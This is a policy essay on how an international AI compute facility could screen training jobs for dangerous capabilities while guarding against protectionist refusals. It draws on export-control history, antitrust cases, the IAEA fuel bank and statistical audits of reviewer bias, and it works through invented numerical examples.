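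Conditions can be too weak to remove a danger, or so burdensome that they block the applicant. Kimi remained good at hacking even after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. A model might also pass a test and then gain the dangerous ability when a user trains it further. A hostile reviewer, meanwhile, could add conditions until the applicant ran out of money. A deadline for listing all the conditions would limit this, with an exception for dangers that the tests reveal during training.

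The facility also has to decide who must prove what. In trade disputes under Article XX, the government invoking the exception has to show that its measure is necessary. Putting the whole burden on the facility in the same way would be too generous to an applicant whose model might help kill thousands of people. It would be reasonable to require the applicant to show that its job passes the safety tests, and the facility to show that no condition short of refusal would be enough.

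### When a dangerous ability is already available

American export law has a procedure for lifting controls on goods that buyers can get elsewhere. In 1977 Congress directed the government not to control products that were freely available to the Soviet bloc from other countries, unless the president determined that national security required controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an item must actually be available from a source outside the United States, be comparable in quality, and be available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

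The procedure seldom lifted a control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and completed nine. Only two of the nine led to decontrol because of foreign availability, for automatic wafer saws and a type of infrared laser detector. In three cases the department decided the items had never needed a licence, and in four it found no foreign availability. The completed cases took an average of 16 months, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the law, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months.

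The delay arose partly because it was hard to find out what foreign factories could make, and partly because Commerce was reluctant to publish a decision that the Defense Department opposed, although the law required only consultation. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that an item was available abroad but had never disputed a finding that an item was unavailable. Defense may have been right in individual cases, but it had reason to err towards control, since it would be blamed if an export helped someone build a weapon and not if a company lost a sale.

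Exporters still had to wait after a positive finding. Commerce published its decision on wafer saws in July 1986, but it needed CoCom's approval and did not lift its controls on sales to the Soviet bloc until March 1987. It took two of those months to clear the cables instructing the American delegation to request that approval. Commerce reached several more positive findings in late 1987, including one for machines that attach wires to chips. Few companies had asked for an assessment, according to an earlier GAO report.

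The procedure worked faster in a later case. In July 2014 a trade association for chip equipment makers argued that China already had its own plasma etching tools, which carve circuits into silicon. American officials visited a Chinese producer and a factory using one of its machines, and confirmed the claim in February 2015, five months after formally opening the assessment (Federal Register, 2015). The government still kept the control in place, but it proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement remove the item from its list, and in May it made the tools eligible for an exception to the licence requirement.

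By June 2026 the regulations on foreign availability were badly out of date. They still referred to CoCom, which closed in 1994, and still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, among the countries to which the United States restricts exports. They also cited the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, according to Hogan Lovells' *Export Control Reform 2.0* (2018). Officials can consider foreign availability in other ways. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its licence requirements for certain cameras partly because they were commercially available worldwide, though it also added controls on other cameras.

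A compute facility would need to adapt the test, because under a global cap a refused applicant could not lawfully buy computing time elsewhere. Reviewers should consider whether the dangerous ability, rather than the computing time, is already available. An applicant could show that anyone can download a model equally good at designing toxins, and reviewers would have to answer by a deadline. The American experience suggests that no agency should be able to delay the answer simply by disagreeing.

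Availability is a weaker argument for AI than for wafer saws, because one careless release could lead the facility to approve many more dangerous models. Under the American procedure, the president can keep a control in place but must then negotiate with the relevant foreign governments to end the supply. Negotiators cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Reviewers should therefore also ask how much a new model would add, for instance by being easier to use or cheaper to run. They should count a model as available only on the terms its owner sets. If a company rents out a protein model and checks every customer, reviewers should not count the model as available to a terrorist.

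### Competitors as judges

American courts have dealt several times with firms that judged their rivals. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961), a manufacturer had sued a trade association that tested gas burners and issued a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that competitors influenced the tests, that the association had improperly refused to approve its burners, and that two gas distributors would not supply gas for them. The Court held only that the lower court should not have dismissed the complaint, and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

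*Allied Tube* (1988) is much better documented. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. A company asked it to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. One of the association's professional panels agreed, and the proposal went to a vote at the 1980 annual meeting. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid over $100,000 in expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

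The steel group had broken none of the association's rules. There was also a scientific basis for concern that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes, and the jury found that Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. The jury still found the company liable because it had subverted the association's process and there were less restrictive ways to oppose the product. The U.S. Supreme Court refused the company the immunity that protects lobbying of the government. It added that an association could not validate such conduct by adopting rules that lacked safeguards against members with an economic interest.

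The steel makers had both a sincere safety concern and a commercial motive, as an incumbent's safety staff might. The case is useful for AI because the court did not have to choose between the two. The steel makers' concern about fumes entitled them to present evidence, but not to decide the matter.

A body with official status can still be protectionist. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, and six of its eight members were dentists, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*. Mintz's *No Active State Supervision, No Antitrust Immunity* (2015) reports that the board sent 47 official letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The FTC's *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners* alleges that these providers charged much less than dentists. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled six to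 three that competition law applies to a board controlled by market participants unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not compete in the market.

According to The National Law Review, Justice Alito objected in dissent that practitioners typically staff medical and dental boards, and that the ruling would create practical problems. An AI facility would face a severe version of this problem, because few people can assess an advanced training run and many of them work for incumbents.

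Recusal would still be possible if the facility divided the work. A toxicologist at a public laboratory can judge whether a model's designs are dangerous without knowing how to train one. An engineer can check that a run stays within its approved limits without deciding whether to approve it. Anyone who works for a competitor, recently worked for one or owns shares in one would take no part in the decision. Competitors could submit evidence, but the applicant would see it and could respond.

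Recusal does not remove every conflict of interest. An academic reviewer may hope for a job at the incumbent, and an inspector may favour companies from their own country. The draft treaty makes such national favouritism worse by giving American and Chinese inspectors a veto each. A reviewer from a third country could examine any refusal that benefits a company from the refusing inspector's country, although the reviewer's government may depend on the United States or China.

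### Conditions written before anyone applies

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes and keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most power reactors, as a supplier of last resort for countries without an enrichment plant. Donors including the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States provided more than $100 million, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010, according to the Arms Control Association (2015).

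Any IAEA member can apply. The IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the Bank* lists the conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get fuel from the market, another state or any other source.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report concluded that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state.
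- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the fuel.

The state must also sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed.

None of these conditions depends on whether the state competes with a fuel supplier or plans to build its own enrichment plant. The Board set them before it knew who would apply, so it could not tailor them to a particular buyer. The Director General applies them, which leaves member governments less room to bargain over each request.

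One condition is easier to abuse because the Board consists of member states, including fuel suppliers, and a supplier could raise a doubtful safeguards issue to make a state ineligible. There is no evidence that anyone has tried. The bank began operating in Kazakhstan in December 2019 with 90 tonnes of uranium, and by August 2024 no country had asked for any, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The conditions are a good model on paper, but they have not been tested in a dispute.

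A compute facility could publish a list of narrowly defined hazards, such as designing toxins deadlier than known ones, and require reviewers to cite one when they refuse a job. The list will miss some dangers, because AI researchers cannot foresee everything a new model might do. Reviewers should therefore be able to halt a job for, say, 60 days over an unlisted hazard. To halt it for longer, the facility would have to add the hazard to the list and so apply it to incumbents too.

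Every refusal should also expire, perhaps after six months, unless reviewers renew it based on current evidence. This follows the food-safety agreement, which requires governments to review provisional measures. Expiry would help most when the original reason for a refusal has weakened, for example because biologists have developed a treatment for the toxins concerned.

A workload should not be approved automatically when a refusal expires or reviewers miss a deadline. In the 1980s both houses of Congress passed bills under which an export would need no licence if Commerce missed its deadline for deciding on foreign availability. That default is tolerable for a wafer saw, but not for a model that might help someone kill thousands. The case could instead go to a different panel, with the applicant keeping its place in the queue.

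### The drug-design firm under these rules

Suppose the 40-person firm applies again, and a reviewer on loan from the incumbent wants to refuse. That reviewer is recused. The incumbent submits a paper to argue that protein models are dangerous, and the firm answers it. A toxicologist then identifies toxin design as the relevant listed hazard and proposes approval with conditions. The firm would leave toxin data out of its training, pause training for tests at four points, and keep the finished model on the facility's computers, so it would not need a secure site of its own. Pharmaceutical companies could use the model there remotely.

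Suppose these conditions reduce the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, and cost the firm and its customers $4 million of the model's $40 million benefit. An attack would still cause $300 billion of damage.

| Decision | Expected harm (millions) | Benefit (millions) | Benefit minus harm (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve without conditions | $30 | $40 | $10 |
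| Approve with conditions | $6 | $36 | $30 |

The conditions make the job safer and also harder to refuse dishonestly. Without them, a biased reviewer could justify refusing by overstating the chance of an attack by about a third. With them, the reviewer would have to overstate it sixfold. Even a reviewer who openly counted the incumbent's $15 million gain would approve, because $6 million plus $15 million is less than $36 million. A biased reviewer could still claim that the conditions would not work, but tests during the run would provide evidence on whether they did.

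The same rules allow an honest refusal. If the original chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the conditions would reduce it only to 1 in 5,000. The expected harm would then be $60 million, so reviewers should refuse. They should also stop the run if the model began designing new toxins at one of the pauses.

Equal treatment matters most if the firm's model and the incumbent's get similar test results. The facility would then have to impose the same customer limits on the incumbent or explain why the firm's model was more dangerous. If the incumbent's model had never been given the test, the facility could not refuse the firm for failing it until both models had been tested.

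The deadlines might help the firm survive. If reviewers had two months to decide and a refusal lasted six months, the firm would get a new decision while it still had ten months of cash. Ten months might not be enough to finish training and find customers, so the rules would help it much more by getting the first decision right than by correcting a bad one.

The firm's patient records remain a problem because the hospitals forbid disclosure. Reviewers could run agreed checks on the records inside the hospitals' own systems. This would restrict the firm less than refusal, but reviewers could miss hazardous data that the checks did not cover.

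### Evasion, secret evidence and powerful states

Published criteria help people who want to evade them. A group seeking a toxin could divide its project into harmless-looking jobs, or it could stay just below a threshold, as Nvidia lawfully did with the H20 chip. But a facility can publish its standards and the hazards it screens for while keeping its test questions and detection methods secret. Keeping the standards secret too would favour incumbents, who would still learn them because they apply more often and can hire former reviewers.

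An applicant cannot tell whether a secret test is fair. An independent reviewer could check by giving the same test to the incumbent's model, without revealing the questions.

Secret intelligence is harder to deal with. A government might know from an informant that a firm's owner has links to a weapons programme, and disclosing this could get the informant killed. In some immigration cases, Britain allows security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who cannot see it. The facility could use similar advocates, but they are an imperfect substitute for disclosure, because an advocate who has read the evidence generally cannot discuss it with the client, who may have an innocent explanation.

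Officials may also withhold evidence for reasons that have little to do with informants. GAO found in 1988 that Commerce and Defense did not fully share their evidence on foreign availability even with each other. Commerce offered to let Defense read its files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted copies. A compute facility should therefore require a government to show its evidence at least to a cleared reviewer. If the government refused, its objection could halt the job for at most the 60 days allowed for an unlisted hazard.

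Powerful states are the most serious obstacle. The United States has refused to let WTO panels judge its security measures, and it would hardly give a new AI body more authority. States do sometimes comply with rulings they dislike, as China did when it ended its rare earth export quotas in 2015 after losing the case. But in April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, this time citing national security, where Article XX's proviso does not apply. A facility that held ordinary refusals to strict standards but did not review states' security refusals would encourage states to cite security in the same way.

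The United States and China would probably insist on an override anyway. It could be limited as in the American foreign availability procedure, where the president must personally invoke the override and then try to remove the foreign source. A state could block a job at a compute facility against the reviewers' advice, but only publicly and in its own name. The block would last six months and also apply to similar jobs from the state's own companies. This would discourage protectionism, because a state could not block the drug-design firm without also halting the incumbent's next protein model.

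A state could still shield a company that had no similar job planned, or leave the facility. The American and Chinese governments would most likely accept these limits if each feared the other's refusals more than it valued its own freedom to refuse. The drug-design firm's government could not offer either of them that bargain, so it would have the best chance of influencing the rules before the facility opened, when the two powers might still want other countries to join the cap.

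## Auditing refusals for bias, and remedies

A facility could adopt good rules and still employ reviewers who apply them unfairly. This is seldom clear from a single file and easier to detect across several hundred refusals. If reviewers become more cautious whenever an applicant competes with an incumbent, danger alone probably doesn't explain their caution.

In *Hidden protectionism* (2019), the economists Grundke and Moser built a database of US import refusals under product standards from 2002 to 2014. They found that refusals reduced exports to the United States, mainly from developing countries and mainly when officials had not analysed a sample of the product. The effect was strongest during the subprime crisis and its aftermath. Officials also enforced the standards more strictly in the crisis, although the quality of imports had not fallen. Any one of those refusals might have been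 justified, and Grundke and Moser conclude only that the pattern is consistent with protectionism.

Auditors at a compute facility could separate refusals based on a test from those based on a reviewer's opinion. They could also check whether reviewers refuse more applicants who are not incumbents when computing time is scarce, since incumbents gain most from the freed hours then.

### What reviewers should record

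Auditors can compare only what someone wrote down at the time. For each job, the facility should record:

- the applicant's size and country, and whether it competes with an incumbent
- the hazard class, who assigned it, and whether they relied on a test
- the outcome, including withdrawals and files returned without a decision
- the date of each step, and who was holding the file
- any conditions, what they cost, and later changes to them
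- each reviewer's employers, shareholdings and other ties

American export statistics show why withdrawn and returned applications matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security can return an application without a decision if the exporter provides too little information. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts the approval rate for exports to China from 2018 to 2022 at about 93 percent when those cases are excluded and 73 percent when they are included. Firms that expect a refusal mostly don't apply, so a facility should also log enquiries that never became applications.

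Delay is just as easy to hide. The bureau reported an average of 62 days for the applications it processed in 2025, within its 90-day limit, but that average leaves out applications still waiting. Companies told the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents exporters, that some applications had been pending for one to two years. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely. Both critics have a stake in the outcome, but a count of pending applications by age would test their claims.

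Britain's new licensing system measures processing time from the exporter's most recent amendment, so a reviewer could make a slow case look quick by asking for an amendment in the fifth month. A compute facility should measure processing time from the first submission and separately record the days it spent waiting for the applicant.

### What export-control bodies publish

Britain publishes far more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which releases no denial data. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), officials refused 508 individual licences in 2025, or 3.6 percent of the applications they finalised. They cited the risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use in 437 decisions, often alongside other reasons. The government also publishes processing times and appeal results, and the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic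 export controls licensing data* describes an online tool that filters licences by destination and type of goods.

The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) puts the 2025 refusal rate for the main licence type at 5 percent. The annual report gives a lower rate, 3.6 percent, largely because it also counts applications that turned out to need no licence. Both figures are legitimate, so a compute facility should publish the underlying counts. The British refusal tables do not group exporters by size or identify buyers that compete with British firms, so they are of limited use for detecting protectionism.

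In its account of licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives a total of about 30,500 applications but no count of denials. Two years earlier, the bureau had reported approving 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, a bill that a House committee approved 44 to 0, would require quarterly reports to Congress on the number of approvals, denials, returned files and pending cases, but would not require a breakdown by type of applicant.

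US Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) already requires the government to give two congressional committees the applicant, item, buyer, value and decision for applications involving certain listed buyers in arms-embargoed countries. All of this information except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure. The law requires the date of submission but not the date of decision, so the committees could not calculate delays from the required data. It also doesn't require the reason for a denial.

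Confidential files may not stay confidential. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) warned that an exporter could sue over a leak only after its reputation had been damaged. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) explains that on 19 November 2026 the chairman used his legal powers to publish details of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. The applications covered about 3.4 million chips, of which officials approved about 880,000, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). The release gave the public important information, but a small firm might not apply to a compute facility if a politician could publish its training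 plans. The facility should give its case files to auditors who have no power to release them.

The facility could still publish counts by applicant type, hazard class and outcome a few months later, but it would have to merge groups until no single applicant dominated any of them. If it only left out small groups, readers could work out a missing number by subtracting the others from the total. If there were only two incumbents, each could subtract its own jobs from their combined count and learn the other's.

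### A thousand jobs

Suppose a facility has decided 1,000 jobs, and reviewers have refused 10 percent of incumbents' jobs and 22 percent of outsiders':

| Hazard class | Incumbents' jobs | Refused | Outsiders' jobs | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 10 (4%) | 350 | 14 (4%) |
| High | 50 | 20 (40%) | 350 | 140 (40%) |
| All | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 154 (22%) |

Reviewers refused outsiders more often than incumbents by 12 percentage points overall. That gap is about 4.5 standard errors, and chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than two. But the gap disappears within each hazard class. Reviewers refused outsiders more often because half of the outsiders' jobs were rated high-hazard, compared with a sixth of the incumbents'.

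This may be proper, since incumbents might mostly submit routine updates while newcomers try riskier things. But the table would look the same if reviewers had rated newcomers' harmless jobs as high hazard and then treated every high-hazard job alike.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has faced this problem with grants. Its reviewers score each application on several criteria before giving it an overall score. Lab Manager's *Preliminary Criterion Scores Do Not Help Counteract Racial Gap in NIH Grant* reports that Erosheva and colleagues analysed 54,740 applications and found that the criterion scores fully accounted for the gap in preliminary overall scores between Black and White applicants. This shows where the gap arises but does not rule out bias, because the same reviewers also gave the criterion scores.

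A rating can also influence the person who decides. British visa offices used software that rated applications green, amber or red. In early 2017, officers in Croydon refused 3.64 percent of green visit applications, 18.92 percent of amber and 51.41 percent of red, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a report by the UK's immigration inspectorate (ICIBI). Accurate software would produce such a pattern too, but the inspectors warned of confirmation bias, and managers appeared to use the rating to justify particular decisions that the inspectors disputed. Outside general quality checks, managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with the rating, so bias in the rating could easily go unnoticed.

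EIN, an immigration law website, reported that a later inspection found officers did not automatically refuse red applications. It also reported that the government suspended the software in 2020 after two campaign groups took legal action.

### Rating the files again without names

To test the hazard ratings, suppose auditors take 50 high-hazard files from each group, remove the names and give them to new raters. The raters move 20 of the outsiders' files to low hazard, but only 5 of the incumbents'. The shares are 40 and 10 percent, and 25 percent for the two groups together. The standard error of the difference is therefore

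√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.087

The difference of 0.30 is about 3.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in about one audit in a thousand.

If the outsiders' sample is typical, 140 of their 350 high-hazard jobs belonged in the low class. Suppose reviewers had refused 40 percent of the misrated jobs, as they did other high-hazard jobs. Correcting the classes brings back a gap:

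| Corrected class | Incumbents' jobs | Refused | Outsiders' jobs | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 255 | 12 (5%) | 490 | 70 (14%) |
| High | 45 | 18 (40%) | 210 | 84 (40%) |

Reviewers would have refused about 50 fewer outsiders at the normal low-hazard rate of 4 percent. The auditors examined only 50 of the outsiders' files, so the true figure could plausibly be between 35 and 65.

This would be strong evidence that the ratings were unequal, but not that anyone meant to protect an incumbent. The original raters might have found small firms' methods unfamiliar. The outsiders' jobs might also have been closer to the border between the classes, so more of them would change class on any second reading. Auditors can test this second explanation by giving the same files, with the names left on, to another set of new raters. If the same numbers change class as when the names were hidden,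 seeing the names did not cause the difference.

An applicant's name can carry relevant information, such as a firm's history of security breaches, so the facility should rate the danger of the job separately from the applicant's record. Some raters will recognise an applicant from its technique even when its name is hidden. Auditors should therefore ask raters to guess who the applicant is and check whether the result holds when they guess wrong.

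*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports an NIH experiment of this kind. It used 1,200 applications that the agency had already reviewed, 400 of them from Black investigators, and compared scores for the standard versions with scores for versions that concealed the applicant and institution. White investigators' standard applications scored better than Black investigators'. Among matched applications, concealment reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations.

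White applicants' scores got worse after redaction, while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. Nakamura and colleagues discuss two explanations. White applicants may have benefited from a halo effect, in which a good reputation makes the proposal look better. Or the redaction may have damaged applications whose writers expected readers to know who they were. A facility could avoid the second problem by asking every applicant for an anonymous technical description from the start.

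If reviewers trust incumbents too much, they may class some of the incumbents' dangerous jobs as low-hazard. Auditors who recheck only high-hazard files will miss these errors, so they should also recheck some of the incumbents' 250 low-hazard jobs, nearly all of which reviewers approved. This is especially important because a dangerous job classed as low-hazard threatens safety as well as fairness.

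Another method is to keep the proposal the same and change the name. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews* describes an experiment where more than 400 scientists each reviewed three proposals under invented names. Two appeared to come from white men and the third from a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. The names made no consequential difference. This design avoids the damage that redaction can do to proposals, but it tested only the initial reviews, before reviewers discussed the proposals. It would be harder to use for AI, because few firms can train large models and reviewers might notice that an applicant did not exist. The result is also a good reason not to assume that a facility's reviewers are biased without measuring their bias first.

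### What small numbers can hide

If auditors had rechecked only 10 files from each group and moved 4 in one and 1 in the other, the shares would again be 40 and 10 percent. But the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, and luck alone would produce one at least that large in about three audits out of ten. A facility that decides on 30 jobs a year may need several years of records before an audit can distinguish bias from luck.

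Auditors could miss serious bias even at the facility with 1,000 jobs. Suppose reviewers had refused 50 percent of the outsiders' high-hazard jobs instead of 40 percent, which is 35 more refusals. The gap between outsiders and incumbents would be only 1.3 standard errors, because there are just 50 incumbents' jobs for comparison. Auditors can also find bias where there is none. If they compare 20 kinds of applicant, one will probably differ by two standard errors through luck, so they should choose their comparisons before seeing the data.

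An American audit of licences for exports to China has similar limits. The Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that officials had approved contrary to the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If the sample was random, up to about 4 percent of approvals, or 700 licences, could have been wrong. The audit also did not cover refusals. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* points out that it is hard to prove that visa refusals work and easier to see when grants cause problems. The same applies to AI, because nobody can observe what a refused model would have done.

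### Rerunning decisions and restoring time

In the invented audit, the raters identified 20 misrated jobs from outsiders, but there are probably many more. The facility should therefore reconsider all 140 refusals of outsiders' high-hazard jobs, including those whose applicants never complained. It should not simply order reviewers to equalise refusal rates between incumbents and outsiders, since they could do that by refusing incumbents' harmless jobs or approving outsiders' dangerous ones.

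Britain lets exporters appeal refusals to a senior official who took no part in the original decision. In 2025 officials finalised 91 appeals, in a median of 36 days, and overturned 4 refusals. The low number overturned could mean the original decisions were good or that senior officials rarely contradict their colleagues. In *An inspection of administrative reviews*, a report on immigration cases, ICIBI warns that the share of decisions overturned indicates their quality only if the reviews themselves are sound. A compute facility could get a better measure by having a second panel judge a mix of refused and approved applications without seeing the original decisions.

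The prospect of a rerun encourages reviewers to give reasons that others can check. But instead of refusing a job, a biased reviewer may approve it with ruinous conditions or leave the file pending, so applicants need a right to a rerun in those cases too. Applicants can abuse reruns by making small changes each time to learn what the safety tests detect. The facility could limit them to one rerun unless they have new evidence.

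A successful rerun does not restore lost time. The facility could give the applicant replacement computing hours ahead of the queue, but hours that arrive in the last month before a firm runs out of cash are almost useless. If the hours come from a common pool, the reviewer has little reason to be more careful. Taking them from the incumbent that benefited would be a stronger deterrent but might punish a company that had done nothing wrong. The facility could also cheat by offering slow chips, and applicants could file weak jobs to try to win hours they could resell. Requiring the replacement hours to be of equal quality and usable only for the refused job would reduce both problems.

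### Changing what a refusal is worth

A ban on giving refused capacity to the applicant's competitors can help prevent wrong refusals. In the earlier drug-design example, the incumbent stood to gain $15 million from a refusal, including $7 million from using the freed computing time. The ban would reduce that gain to $8 million. Regulators could also compensate every refused applicant without deciding whether the reviewer was at fault, much as non-violation claims work in trade law. Compensation gives the reviewer a reason to approve if it comes out of a budget the reviewer cares about.

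The table compares these remedies for a biased reviewer and a job worth $40 million:

| Remedy | Reviewer's net gain from refusing (millions) | Job with $30 million expected harm | Job with $60 million expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | Wrongly refuses | Refuses |
| Ban on reallocation | $8 | Approves | Refuses |
| Compensation of $15 million | $0 | Approves | Refuses |
| Compensation of $40 million | −$25 | Approves | Wrongly approves |

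Compensation works well only if it matches the reviewer's private gain, which nobody can observe. Even the $15 million payment would lead a reviewer with no private gain to approve a job with an expected harm of $50 million. Paying only the applicant's documented costs, from a levy on all users, would be safer. That could keep a small firm in business, but it would no longer discourage biased refusals, and some applicants might apply for hopeless jobs to collect the money.

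The ban on reallocation does not penalise honest refusals, but incumbents could evade it through an affiliate or benefit indirectly. If the freed hours go to a university ahead of them in the queue, the incumbents move up a place. To prevent this, the facility could hold the hours in reserve until the time for a rerun has passed, and use the reserve for replacement time. The drawback is that chips would sometimes sit idle during a shortage.

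Even with the ban, the incumbent would still gain $8 million from keeping a rival product off the market. An outside competition authority could demand the incumbent's messages to reviewers and check whether a hazard class covers only rivals' products. This would make it riskier for reviewers and incumbents to coordinate a refusal. Because the authority would not be qualified to judge toxins, it should be able to cancel a tainted decision and send the job to a new panel, but not approve the job itself.

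Incumbents could try to use the same procedure against the facility's approvals by complaining, for example, that cheap computing time gave a newcomer an unfair advantage. A national authority might also favour its own country's companies, and the drug-design firm could run out of cash before an investigation ended. The purpose of the review therefore needs to be explicit. In April 2026 Representative Darrell Issa introduced a bill to require a "competitive market review" of some American export licence applications, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). Reviewers could expose protectionism by checking whether a refusal would shield an incumbent, but requiring them to check whether an approval would hurt domestic firms would make protectionism part of the licensing procedure.
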